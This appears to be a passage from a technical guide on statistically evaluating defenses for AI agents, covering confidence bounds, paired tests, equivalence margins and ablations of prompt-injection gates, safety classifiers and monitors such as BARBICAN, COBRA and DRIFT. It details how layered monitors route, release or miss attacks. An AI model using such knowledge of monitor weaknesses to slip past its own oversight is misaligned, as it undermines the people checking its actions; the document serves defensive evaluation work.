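The textbook method fails when a gate lets nothing through, because the standard error is then zero. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, reports such a result for a small cybersecurity model working as an agent. The agent had 32 tasks in areas such as banking and travel, each with two fixed injection attacks, for a total of 64 attacked episodes. The attacker achieved its goal in 16 of them without a guard and in none with a guard that looked for fixed text patterns.

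To see which true rates are compatible with zero successes, suppose that each attack succeeds with probability p. The chance of no success in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the one-sided 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 64, the bound is 4.6%. The quick approximation 3/n gives 4.7%. But the episodes come in pairs that share a task, and if only the 32 tasks are independent, the bound rises to 8.9%. A tester would need 299 independent attempts with no successes to bring the bound below 1%.

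Even the 8.9% bound applies only to these two attacks. A pattern that matches an attack's wording will probably match it in any task, so for attacks with different wording, the experiment is closer to two observations than to 64. With n = 2, the formula gives a bound of 78%, so a company can learn very little from the test about whether the guard would stop an attacker who rephrases the instruction.

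The guard also reduced the number of attacked tasks the agent completed from 42 to 18 of 64, a loss of 37.5 percentage points. Even if only 32 episodes count as independent, a rough interval for the loss is 15 to 60 points. Mayoral-Vilches also tried a guard in which the model itself judged the evidence and the proposed actions. That guard let 2 of the 64 attacks through, and when there was no attack, the number of tasks completed fell only from 23 to 22 of 32.

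### Standard errors or intervals on a chart

Researchers disagree about how to show uncertainty. Miller suggests printing the standard error in parentheses beside or beneath each score, as is common in other sciences. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, objects to drawing it as an error bar, because readers tend to assume the bar almost certainly contains the true value. A bar extending one standard error either side has only about a 68% chance of containing it. According to Arawjo, Google DeepMind and Epoch AI have shown standard errors, METR has drawn 95% intervals, and some developers don't label their bars.

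The two recommendations are compatible, since Arawjo also wants developers to report standard errors and objects only to using them as error bars. But 95% bars make it easy to miss a significant difference, because two results can differ significantly even when their bars overlap a little. If the standard errors are equal and the results are independent, the p-value for the difference is about 0.006 when two 95% bars just touch, and about 0.16 when two bars of one standard error just touch. Arawjo suggests fading the bars out through the 99% and 99.9% intervals so that readers do not see a sharp edge.

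An ablation measures the difference between two versions, so its chart should show a confidence interval for that difference. Separate intervals for the two versions, whatever the style of error bar, don't account for both having run on the same tasks.

### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

Suppose a tester runs the purchasing agent twice on each of 100 attacked tasks, once without the message filter and once with it. A task counts as a success if the agent buys the goods from an honest seller. The agent succeeds on 60 tasks without the filter and 69 with it.

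| | Success with filter | Failure with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Success without filter | 57 | 3 |
| Failure without filter | 12 | 28 |

The filter fixed 12 tasks. It broke 3 others, perhaps because it dropped honest sellers' messages. The other 85 tasks came out the same both times. Statisticians call the 15 tasks whose results changed "discordant pairs".

If the filter had no effect, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test calculates how often 15 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 3. *EvoUndo* (2026), a study of agents that modify their own software, gives the exact form. With b and c for the two counts and X for the number of heads in b + c tosses, p is twice the probability that X is no larger than the smaller count, and never more than 1. Here:

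p = 2 × (1 + 15 + 105 + 455)/2¹⁵ = 0.035

The estimated effect is (12 − 3)/100, or 9 points, and its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n, or 3.8 points. The 95% interval is about 2 to 16 points.

A tester who ignored the pairing and compared 60 of 100 with 69 of 100 would get p = 0.18 and an interval from −4 to 22 points. This analysis includes variation in difficulty between tasks, which cancels out when the two versions are compared task by task. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared the two methods on 40 pairs of language models and found that the unpaired analysis typically needed 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. In *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026), individual success rates had intervals of 15 to 25 points either side, yet a paired test clearly established a gain of 24.3 points.

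Reporting the discordant counts as well as the p-value is good practice because it lets readers see how few episodes a difference may rest on. *NeutronGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents design scientific instruments, reports both for this reason. In Mayoral-Vilches's test, the pattern guard stopped both of the attacks that the model's own guard missed. That makes two discordant pairs and p = 0.5, so the experiment can't show which guard stops more attacks.

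Some discordant pairs arise by chance. If the mean variance within tasks were 0.12, as in the earlier example, two runs of the same system would disagree on about 24 of 100 tasks. McNemar's test accounts for this because chance disagreements are equally likely to go in either direction, but the tester would need to run a particular task several times before concluding that the filter fixed it.

Running each task more times often helps more when comparing two versions than when measuring one. The variance formula still applies, with the difference on each task in place of the score. The variance between tasks then reflects only how much the component's effect differs from task to task, which may be small. The remaining variance comes from randomness between runs, and more runs reduce it. Wang gives figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and two typical models with scores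 near 50%. With one run each and no pairing, the models must differ by about 11 points to reach p < 0.05. Either pairing or averaging over many runs lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

### Resampling the tasks

The bootstrap gives an interval for a difference without a special formula, and it also works when each task has several runs or a graded score. For the filter, it goes as follows:

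1. Draw 100 tasks at random from the 100 in the test, putting each one back after drawing it. Some tasks will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep the results with and without the filter together for each drawn task, and calculate the difference between the two success rates.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the differences.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the 95% interval.

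For the table above, the interval is again about 2 to 16 points. If the tasks come in clusters, the tester resamples whole clusters. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a study of prompt injection, has several attacks for each of 90 cases. It resamples the cases, each with all its attacks, and uses the same draws for every defense, so each defense's difference from no defense is a paired estimate.

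*OSGuard* (2026) uses a paired bootstrap to compare language models as judges of whether a computer agent's actions are safe. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was 16.6 ± 5.9 points more accurate than GPT 5.1. GPT 5.1 scored 3.1 ± 6.2 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so either of those two could be the more accurate judge.

The bootstrap resamples only the observed test results, so if no attack succeeds, every resample also has zero successes and the interval shrinks to a single point. The exact bound is appropriate in that case.

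### Why "not significant" does not mean "does not matter"

A p-value above 0.05 means that the experiment did not rule out zero effect, but it may not have ruled out a large effect either. *GameEngineBench* (2026) compares 11 configurations of coding agents on 110 tasks. Claude Fable 5 solved 21 tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 failed, and Opus solved 5 that Fable failed. Correcting for the study's 55 comparisons raised the p-value from 0.003 to 0.070, so the table lists the pair as a "tie". "Unresolved" would be a better word, because the estimated difference is 14.5 points, with an uncorrected interval of about 6 to 23. Kotawala also warns that failing to meet a benchmark's resolution target does not make two models equal.

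Some experiments cannot reach significance. Suppose a newer purchasing model falls for only 4 of 100 frauds without the reviewer, and the reviewer stops all 4 and causes no new failures. Even this best possible result gives p = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. When all discordant pairs are in the same direction, p < 0.05 requires at least 6 of them. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) describes this problem in a study of gates that replace an agent's doubtful answers. In one comparison, significance required 6 discordant pairs, but the agent had made only 4 errors that a gate could correct.

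Testers can check for this beforehand by counting the failures without the component. Sethi also recommends recording how often the gate acts. On 60 arithmetic problems, three methods never replaced an answer, so their scores are not evidence of whether replacement helps.

An ablation can also leave one outcome almost unchanged and move another. *PRISM* (2026) describes a memory system for agents in which a language model re-ranks the retrieved evidence. When this component was removed, the system got 76 of 1,540 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and got 67 right that it had previously answered wrongly. Accuracy changed by −0.58 points, with a confidence interval from −2.08 to +0.91 and p = 0.479. However, a measure of how highly the system ranked relevant evidence fell by 6.8 points, and the answering model had to read 2,085 more tokens. Whether the component matters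 therefore depends on whether the user cares only about correct answers or also about cost.

### Showing that an effect is negligible

To show that a component makes no important difference, a tester has to set an equivalence margin, the largest effect that would be too small to matter. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) explains the standard procedure, two one-sided tests. One test has to rule out an effect above the margin, and the other an effect below minus the margin. With both tests at the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between those two limits.

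Suppose the company decides in advance that a filter may change the completion rate for legitimate orders by at most 3 percentage points. In a test on 100 legitimate tasks, 3 tasks fail only with the filter and 2 fail only without it. In a larger test on 400 tasks, the counts are 12 and 8.

| Tasks | Effect | McNemar p | 90% interval | Inside ±3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.0 points | 1.00 | −4.7 to +2.7 | No |
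| 400 | −1.0 points | 0.50 | −2.8 to +0.8 | Yes |

The difference is not significant in either test, and the estimate is the same in both. Only the larger test shows that the loss is negligible by the company's standard. If the company would welcome a gain of any size, it needs to check only the lower end of the interval, which is called a non-inferiority test.

A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter in practice. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, uses an equivalence margin of 10 points, which matches the width of its difficulty bands. Four language models did significantly better in one language than in the other, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, so the results were equivalent in practice. In the purchasing test, a filter that loses one order in twelve would count as harmless under the same margin.

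The tester has to base the margin on the decision at stake and fix it before seeing the results. Otherwise, the tester can always pick a margin just wide enough to contain the interval. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports margins set after the results were known and treats them only as bounds on how large the effect could be. One bound, ±0.427, was so wide that the study classes the result as inconclusive.

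## Removing a component and what switching it off means

For an ablation, the tester has to build a version of the system without the component. This is difficult when the component is a gate that receives only some of the traffic. Suppose a purchasing company finds it too slow to run its reviewer model on every payment, so it adds a simple rule that pays familiar suppliers at once, blocks accounts on a fraud list and sends only doubtful payments to the reviewer. The system is now a cascade, in which each stage passes on what it cannot settle, and the reviewer is a routed stage. If the tester switches the reviewer off, they must also decide what happens to the doubtful payments.

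### Allowed, blocked or sent elsewhere

Developers of commercial products already have to decide what happens when a gate fails. Engineers call a gate "fail-open" if inputs pass when it fails and "fail-closed" if they are blocked. If Microsoft's content filter for hosted models is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, with an error message in the response. One of Google Cloud's guardrails blocks inputs by default when the LLM behind it fails, but developers can set it to let them pass. Anthropic's coding agent denies an action when its classifier returns no verdict, and if auto mode is unavailable when a session starts, the user approves actions by hand instead.

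Switching the reviewer "off" in an ablation could also mean any of these policies. If the doubtful payments are allowed, every fraud among them that no later step stops counts toward the reviewer's measured benefit. If they are blocked, no fraud among them gets through either, and the reviewer seems only to release honest payments. If they go to a person, the result depends on that person's decisions.

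*ADR* (2026) describes a system that monitors AI agents at Uber. A cheap triage model clears events that look harmless and passes the rest to a slower reasoning agent. To remove the triage model, the researchers sent every event to the reasoning agent. The share of attacks detected rose from 0.667 to 0.805, false alarms from zero to two, and the cost per task by 29%. (The test has 42 attacks, but 0.805 matches 33 of 41, so one attack seems to be missing from that run.) If they had instead switched the triage model off by letting no events through to the reasoning agent, the system would have detected few attacks or none, and the triage model would have looked indispensable.

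### Four experiments called ablation

To delete a component, the tester switches it off, chooses where its inputs go instead and reruns the test. Deleting the reviewer also disables the rule that selects payments for it and any rule that acts on its answers, so the result measures the combined effect of removing all of them.

In a substitution, the reviewer still receives the doubtful payments, but the test software replaces each of its answers with a constant, "fraud" in one run and "honest" in another. The routing, the thresholds and the later rules stay the same, so any change in the results must come from the reviewer's answers.

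A repair corrects a known fault in the component and changes nothing else. A transplant replaces the component with one that has done well in independent tests. Both show whether the whole system improves when the component does.

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks have a similar problem when they "remove" part of a network, often by replacing its output with zero, its average or its output on some other input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proves that, among methods that remove everything the part conveys about the input, replacing its output with the best possible constant gives the smallest measured loss. The other methods add loss by feeding misleading values to the rest of the network, which makes the part look more important than it is. Deleting a stage of a cascade can have a similar effect, because later stages then get inputs they would not normally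 receive.

### One classifier with three deletion figures

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, carried out all four operations on BARBICAN, a security gateway that their own group developed. It decides which text may pass between a language model and its tools. The first stage looks for known text patterns, and the second compares the text's meaning with known kinds of attack. The third sets two thresholds, one for review and one for blocking. Text that scores between them goes to the fourth stage, a small neural classifier. BARBICAN is fail-closed, so it blocks any text still unresolved after that unless a release rule lets it through.

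The test used 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks. The unmodified gateway blocked 80.67% of the attacks and 4.16% of the benign prompts, exactly reproducing an earlier recorded evaluation. Only 7,453 prompts reached the classifier, and 96.82% of those were attacks, compared with about 30% of the rest. The earlier stages had therefore separated most of the attacks from most of the benign prompts.

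| What happened to the classifier | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Deleted, with its prompts treated as allowed | 674 |
| Deleted, with its prompts left unresolved | 135 |
| Deleted, with the gateway's own fallback | 12 |
| Kept, but its answer is always "attack" | 12 |
| Kept, but its answer is always "benign" | 140 |

The largest of the three deletion figures is 56 times the smallest, although all three are for the same classifier and the same prompts. The fallback figure equals the "attack" figure because BARBICAN treats an unavailable classifier as if it had returned "attack".

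In the version that changed 674 decisions, the share of attacks blocked fell from 80.67% to 75.29%. Most of that 5.4-point drop comes from how the classifier was deleted, although an ordinary ablation table would show all of it as the classifier's contribution. Once the 7,453 prompts counted as allowed, the rule that blocks unresolved prompts no longer applied to them. A later check blocked 6,767 of them again, and the other 686 went through, 674 more than the 12 that the unmodified gateway releases.

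Replacing the classifier's answer with a constant "attack" made the gateway block the 12 prompts that it normally releases. All 12 were attacks, so the constant did slightly better than the classifier. With a constant "benign", the gateway released another 140 prompts. The classifier's answer can therefore change the outcome for only 152 of the 7,453 prompts, all of which are attacks.

### Why a routed stage can change so little

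To see the limit, suppose ten doubtful payments reach the purchasing company's reviewer. A payment goes out if the reviewer answers "honest" and the amount is below 100 dollars. Otherwise it stays blocked. Payments 1, 2 and 3 are below 100 dollars. Payments 3 and 10 are honest, and the other eight are frauds.

| Version | Payments that go out | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Flawless reviewer | 3 | 9 |
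| Always "fraud" | None | 8 |
| Always "honest" | 1, 2, 3 | 7 |
| Deleted, payments allowed | All ten | 2 |
| Deleted, payments blocked | None | 8 |

The 100-dollar rule blocks payment 10 whatever the reviewer answers, so even a flawless reviewer can't prevent that error. Deleting the reviewer and allowing the payments makes it appear responsible for seven correct decisions, but its answers affect only three payments. Most of the apparent benefit comes from the rule that keeps large doubtful payments blocked.

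The general argument has three assumptions. The release rules may use only the stage's answer, "attack" or "benign", and not, for example, its confidence. Decisions about inputs that never reach the stage must not depend on it. The decision on one input must not change how the system handles later ones.

Let B be the set of inputs that reach the stage, and let A be the inputs in B that the system releases if the stage answers "benign". The system blocks every other input in B whatever the stage answers. Two versions of the stage can therefore lead to different decisions only on inputs in A. The two constants lead to different decisions on every input in A, so comparing the two substitution runs identifies all of A.

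Now suppose that A contains h benign inputs and f attacks, and that a particular classifier releases x of the benign inputs and y of the attacks. Compared with always answering "attack", which releases nothing, each benign input released adds a correct decision and each attack released removes one:

gain over always "attack" = x − y ≤ h

Always answering "benign" releases everything in A. The classifier improves on this by blocking attacks and does worse by blocking benign inputs:

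gain over always "benign" = (f − y) − (h − x) ≤ f

A classifier can therefore make at most the smaller of h and f more correct decisions than the better of the two constants. For the ten payments, h is 1 and f is 2, so a reviewer can make at most one more correct decision than always answering "fraud" would, and the flawless reviewer achieves this. In BARBICAN's test, h is 0 and f is 152, so no classifier in that position could beat a program that always answers "attack".

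If π is the share of attacks in B, then h can be at most (1 − π) times the size of B. For BARBICAN that limit would be 237 prompts. The release rules reduce it to zero, so judging only by how many benign prompts reach the classifier would have been too optimistic.

### A better classifier in the same place

BARBICAN's classifier was faulty because of a wrong setting in its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The setting inserted an "unknown" token between words, which stretched one 29-token text to 51 tokens. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş measured the effect using the AUC, the area under a curve that plots attacks caught against false alarms at every threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign prompt, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The faulty classifier had an AUC of 0.392, so it tended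 to score benign prompts above attacks. Correcting the setting raised the AUC to 0.855.

Repairing the classifier slightly lowered the gateway's overall accuracy, from 88.26% to 88.09%. 48 decisions became wrong and 7 became right, a statistically significant loss by McNemar's test. The repaired classifier answered "benign" 2,747 times, up from 1,342, and 93.3% of those answers were wrong. Almost all the prompts were attacks, and in such a set even a good classifier's "benign" answers are mostly mistakes. The gateway released 53 prompts instead of 12, and all 53 were attacks.

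For the transplant, the researchers used Prompt Guard 2, a publicly available classifier. Its AUC on the prompts that reach this stage was 0.916. It correctly labeled 202 of those prompts as benign, but the gateway still blocked all 202. The transplant changed only 16 decisions, 12 for the better and 4 for the worse, which was too few for a statistically significant difference.

The same classifier changed 1,015 decisions when placed in the second stage instead. The share of attacks blocked rose from 80.67% to 81.31%, and the share of benign prompts blocked fell from 4.16% to 3.69%. The second stage helps decide which prompts need review, so its scores have a much more direct effect on the outcome.

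The limit applies only to a particular configuration, and changing another part of the system can change it. With Prompt Guard 2 already in the second stage, adding it to the fourth changed another 777 decisions, 724 of them for the worse. The new second-stage scores had activated a release rule that the original gateway never used in the test, and the classifier's "benign" answers now let attacks through.

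A separate check set of 900 attacks and 1,103 benign prompts rules out the possibility that the classifier had no influence only because nearly all the prompts that reached it were attacks. In this set, attacks made up 43.65% of the prompts that reached the classifier. Prompt Guard 2 correctly labeled 114 of those prompts as benign, but the release rules still blocked all 114. BARBICAN was also not a strong defense on this set. It blocked 31.2% of the attacks and 18.0% of the benign prompts, while Prompt Guard 2 on its own blocked 78.2% of the attacks and 16.9% of the benign prompts.

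### When the quality of a stage shows

Deleting a component is not always misleading. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also simulated a cascade of public classifiers, in which Prompt Guard 2 blocks the prompts it scores highest, allows those it scores lowest and sends the rest to Llama Guard 3. On the same 25,000 prompts, 3,541 reached Llama Guard 3, and 47.75% of these were attacks. Of those 3,541 prompts, Llama Guard 3 could release the 2,009 it classified as benign, and 1,231 of them really were benign.

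Deleting the component and allowing the prompts changed 2,253 decisions, while the constant "attack" changed 1,288 and the constant "benign" changed 721. Llama Guard 3 made 972 more correct decisions than the constant "attack" and 519 more than the constant "benign". The releasable prompts included 778 attacks, so no classifier could have gained more than 778 correct decisions over the constant "benign", and Llama Guard 3 achieved two-thirds of that.

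The researchers then varied which prompts went to the second classifier. When at least 97% of those prompts were attacks, no classifier could have gained more than 80 correct decisions per 3,000 prompts. A classifier that separated attacks from other prompts almost perfectly, with its threshold reset for each group of prompts, gained between 31 and 52. Llama Guard 3 was also tested with a threshold chosen for general traffic. Once the share of attacks passed a point between 74% and 88%, depending on the release rule, it did worse than giving every prompt whichever single answer was right more often.

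Deletion can also make a stage look less important than it is. When the release rule covered a tenth of the prompts, deletion with the prompts allowed changed more than nine times as many decisions as substitution. When the rule covered all of them, deletion changed 0.24 to 0.68 times as many. A tester therefore can't correct a deletion figure by assuming it is always too high.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast filter that checks the coding agent's riskier actions and a slower classifier that rechecks only the ones the filter flags. A table in the article reports the filter's results on its own. The article doesn't call this a substitution, but the results are the same as if the slower classifier were replaced with one that always answered "block".

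| Version | Ordinary actions blocked (10,000) | Real dangerous actions missed (52) | Simulated data thefts missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and slower classifier | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower classifier released about 810 of the 850 ordinary actions that the filter had flagged, so its answers clearly affect the outcome. It also let more dangerous actions through, but the size of that increase is uncertain because, with only 52 real cases, the Wilson interval for the 17% is about 9% to 30%. These figures come from a version that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a newer model may do better.

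In other systems, reading the code is enough to show that a stage can't affect a decision. SafeHarness, an independently built defense that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş inspected, calls a language model only after a text pattern has matched. It then raises an alarm if either the pattern or the model indicates an attack. Since the pattern has already matched, the model's answer can't affect the alarm. The model also rewrites the text that the agent receives, which may help, but counting alarms wouldn't measure that benefit.

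### Constant verdicts as an automated check

Software developers have similarly used constants to check whether their tests detect broken code. In the experiments in *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (2016), researchers replaced the entire logic of a method, a named block of code, with a fixed return value. Betka and Wagner (2021), in *Extreme mutation testing in practice*, applied this to a semiconductor industry program with more than 11,000 tests. For example, they made a method that returns yes or no always return yes, and then always return no. For 291 of the 2,041 methods (14%), no test failed under any replacement.

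The 291 methods may still have been useful. Betka and Wagner examined 25 of them and found that 8 had tests that checked nothing and 3 had incomplete tests. The other 14 performed secondary tasks, such as logging, that the tests were not meant to cover. A safety component that does no better than a constant answer needs the same follow-up. Its answers may be unable to affect the outcome, they may be no better than chance, or the test may contain too few cases to show the difference.

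Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş turn the idea into a check that developers can run automatically whenever they change the code:

1. Run the system unchanged, then run it with the stage's answer fixed to "benign". The inputs that reach the stage and that the second run releases are the set A.
2. Work out the result for the constant "attack" by counting every input that reaches the stage as blocked. This doesn't require another run.
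3. Test whether the stage makes significantly more correct decisions than each constant.
4. If at least 25 benign inputs are releasable, also compare the stage with random answers that contain "attack" as often as its own do.
5. Reject the change if the stage fails a comparison, unless the developers have declared that they keep it for another reason.

The researchers tried the check on 42 versions of the simulated cascade, which combined seven selections of prompts with three release rules and two classifiers. They introduced four faults into each version, one at a time. When they closed the release rule, so that no "benign" answer could release anything, the check detected the fault in all 42 cases. Comparing overall accuracy with that of the previous version detected it in 20. Monitoring the classifier's AUC never detected it, because the classifier itself had not changed. The AUC was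 better at detecting faults inside the classifier. It detected reversed scores in 36 cases, compared with 31 for the check.

The study reports no false alarms, but it counts an alarm as false only if the classifier significantly beats both constants. Even without any deliberate fault, the check flagged the stage in 25 of the 42 cases because the stage did not beat both constants. Those flags may be correct, but developers who adopt the check can expect many of them and will need time to decide whether each stage is worth keeping.

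### What 19 defenses report

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also examined how papers on 19 layered defenses against prompt injection measure what each part contributes. Sixteen remove components or test them in isolation. Five swap a different model into a stage, but none substitutes a constant. None reports what share of the inputs reaching a later stage are attacks, which readers need to interpret the ablation. Only *ADR* fully explains where the inputs of a deleted stage go, and three others explain it partly. The 19 are a sample, not a systematic review, and the researchers used a language model to help classify them.

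They recommend that every ablation of a routed stage report three things:

- How many inputs reach the stage, what share of them are attacks, how many a "benign" answer can release and how many of those are benign.
- Whether the inputs of the deleted stage were allowed, blocked or sent to a fallback, and which of the system's internal states count as a block. BARBICAN has a state called "allow limited", in which the request still goes ahead. Counting it as a block would remove nearly all of the classifier's measured effect.
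- The results with each constant beside the result of the deletion, and the result of a transplant if a stronger component exists.

The two constants need at most two extra runs, so the recommendation is cheap to follow even when a full ablation study is not.

The bound holds wherever its three assumptions do, but the evidence for how large the differences can be is narrower. The full set of experiments covers one gateway, and the researchers who built it also chose the experiments, although they released the records of every run. Of the 25,000 prompts, 20,519 came from their own generator. Many are near-copies, but the main conclusions held when they treated each group of near-copies as one unit.

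The experiments also classified fixed prompts rather than running an agent on tasks. In an agent, the decision on one action often changes what comes next. Anthropic explains that when the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal with an instruction to find a safer path. If the purchasing company's gate blocks a payment, the agent may likewise try another seller, and the gate then receives payments that it otherwise would not have. This breaks the third assumption, so the number of releasable inputs in one run no longer limits what the reviewer can change. The tester can still hold the reviewer's answer at each constant in turn, but has to rerun the tasks in full and compare the attack success rate and benign utility across repeated runs.

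## Components that overlap or interact

An agent protocol usually has several safety components, and the effect of removing one depends on which others remain. Suppose the purchasing company screens sellers' messages with two filters, one that looks for known phrases and one that uses a language model to judge the meaning. A tester runs the same 100 attacked tasks with both filters, with each one alone and with neither, and counts the attacks that succeed. For simplicity, assume that repeating an attack with the same filters would give the same result.

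| | Without the model filter | With the model filter |
|---|---|---|
| Without the phrase filter | 40 | 10 |
| With the phrase filter | 10 | 8 |

### Three designs and three answers

The most common ablation design removes one component at a time from the full system. Removing either filter raises attack success from 8% to 10%, so each appears to lower it by only 2 points. These individual effects add up to 4 points, but the two filters together lower attack success by 32 points.

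A cumulative design starts with no filters and adds them one at a time. Whichever filter the tester adds first gets credit for 30 points, and the other gets 2.

A factorial design runs every combination of components, which here means all four cells of the table. Of the 40 attacks that succeed against the undefended agent, either filter alone would stop 28, each filter stops another 2 that the other misses, and 8 get past both. Removing a filter and adding it first give different results because removal counts only the 2 attacks that it alone stops, while adding it first also counts the 28 that the other filter would have stopped.

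The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, splits the shared attacks evenly. Write v(S) for the number of attacks that a set S of components prevents. The Shapley value of component i is then:

the average, over every order in which the tester could add the components, of v(those added before i, plus i) − v(those added before i)

Two filters can be added in two orders, so each filter's Shapley value is (30 + 2)/2, or 16 points. Shapley values always add up to the effect of the whole set, which is 32 points here.

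Each number answers a different practical question.

| Decision | Relevant number |
|---|---|
| Drop one filter and keep the other | 2 points |
| Install a first filter where there is none | 30 points |
| Buy a second filter when one is already running | 2 points |
| Drop both filters | 32 points |
| Divide credit or a budget between the two filters' developers | 16 points each |

No change that the company could make to its filters would move attack success by 16 points, so the Shapley value is a poor guide to what to switch off. Removal figures are dangerous for a different reason. A manager who sees that removing either filter adds only 2 points may delete both, which raises attack success from 8% to 40%. It is safer to delete one filter and repeat the test, which would show that removing the other would now add 30 points.

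Some components instead depend on each other. In the purchasing agent, the reviewer model only produces a score, and the rule that holds low-scoring payments can't work without that score. Attack success might be 40% with neither component, 40% with either alone and 8% with both. Removing either one from the full system then raises attack success by 32 points, while adding them one at a time lowers it only when the second is added, by 32 points. Each has a Shapley value of 16 points, the same as each of the two filters that duplicate each other's work. Shapley values alone therefore don't show whether a component is redundant or essential, so readers also need the results for each combination.

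Statisticians call the change in one component's effect when another is present an interaction. For the two filters it is 30 − 2, or 28 points. Some overlap is unavoidable, because two filters can't both prevent the same attack. If each filter stopped three-quarters of the attacks independently of the other, 40% × ¼ × ¼, or 2.5%, of attacks would get past both, and removing either filter would raise that rate by 7.5 points. The actual rate with both filters is 8%, well above 2.5%, so the filters tend to miss the same attacks.

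Interactions are also harder to measure than single effects because an interaction is a difference between two differences. With separate runs of equal size for each of the four combinations, its standard error is √2 times that of one removal effect, so a tester needs twice as many runs per combination for the same precision.

### When another check hides the effect

In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, STEER-Bench, with this problem in mind. They used it to test COBRA, their own defense for agents that operate websites and other software. COBRA plans the task before the agent sees any web content, then checks each outgoing request and tool call against the plan's restrictions. Each of STEER-Bench's nine attack suites targets one of COBRA's protections. The researchers ran all 199 attack cases twice,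 once with the complete defense and once with only the targeted protection disabled.

No attack succeeded against the complete defense. With the targeted protection disabled, every attack succeeded in four suites, and 55% to 80% succeeded in the other five, where another check blocked the rest. The 55% figure comes from a suite of 33 cases on how COBRA handles trusted values, where about 18 attacks succeeded and 15 failed. Zingrillo and colleagues report the blocked cases and do not credit them to the disabled protection.

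The runs with a protection disabled are also a useful control, because they show that most of the attacks could have worked.

Two of the suites have only five cases, and McNemar's test can't reach p < 0.05 with fewer than six changed results. Since COBRA's checks are deterministic code, a log of which check blocked each attack would be more informative here than a p-value. The suites also contain only attacks chosen to hit a particular protection, so they can't show how much attack success would rise without that protection in a more ordinary mix of attacks.

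When one component hides the effect of another, a tester can remove the first to measure the second. On OS-Harm, an existing benchmark, COBRA's fixed plan was enough to stop all 51 attacks, and an earlier system with such a plan but no request check also stopped them all. Removing COBRA's request check would therefore not have changed the result. Zingrillo and colleagues instead ran the 21 cases involving unauthorized web requests on a simpler agent that they had told to obey the planted instructions. The check blocked all 21 requests, which went out when it was absent, and still allowed the corresponding legitimate operations.

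That result shows what the check would do if the plan failed. Developers usually add a second layer to protect against such a failure, but its value also depends on how often the first layer fails, which the experiment doesn't measure.

Protections can also interact in ways that disrupt legitimate work. COBRA produced false alarms in 4 of 138 cases without an attack, when restrictions from nested parts of the plan combined to block an action the user wanted.

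### Adding components in sequence

*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a mostly cumulative design to test a defense with three components. A planner fixes the permitted tool calls before the agent starts, a validator allows some departures from that plan, and an isolator removes conflicting instructions from tool results before the agent stores them. The test used 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases from the AgentDojo benchmark. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so effect sizes may differ with current models.

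| Components | Benign utility (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.55 | 30.67 |
| Planner | 43.22 | 2.14 |
| Planner and validator | 58.48 | 5.41 |
| Planner, validator and isolator | 57.29 | 1.35 |
| Isolator only | 61.49 | 8.96 |

The planner nearly eliminated successful attacks but lowered benign utility by about 20 points. Adding the validator recovered 15 of those points and raised the attack success rate by about 3 points. The validator has nothing to validate without the planner, so a developer would be choosing between the planner alone and the planner with the validator, even though the validator looks like a component that weakens security when taken as a separate step.

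The last row is the most useful one for judging the isolator. As the final addition, it lowered attack success by 4.1 points. On its own, it lowered it by 21.7. If the planner and validator count as a single component, the table even contains a complete factorial design:

| | Without the isolator | With the isolator |
|---|---|---|
| Without planner and validator | 30.67 | 8.96 |
| With planner and validator | 5.41 | 1.35 |

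A developer who already has the isolator would therefore gain 7.6 points of security from the other two components, not 25.3, and would lose 4.2 points of benign utility. With only 97 user tasks, that loss amounts to about four tasks, and Li and colleagues give no confidence intervals. They also did not test the planner and isolator without the validator, so it is unclear whether the validator still lets more attacks through when the isolator is present.

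A sequence can also give a component credit for repairing damage that an earlier one caused. Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026), in *POIROT*, studied a protocol that is not a gate. After a team of agents has failed at a task, the agents vote on which agent or other part of the system was responsible. In the simplest version, they vote after reading the log. The researchers then added three steps:

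1. Each agent writes an assessment of its own and the others' behavior before voting.
2. Each agent also reads everyone else's assessments.
3. The agents question one another.

Averaged over all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks, the first step raised accuracy by 8.6 points, the second lowered it by 12.9 and the third raised it by 0.4.

The full protocol never significantly beat the version that stopped after the first step, and it did significantly worse in four of the nine combinations. The extra steps also used more computation. Testing only the protocol as a whole would have missed this and given an encouraging result, because the full version beat a single LLM evaluator in eight of the nine combinations.

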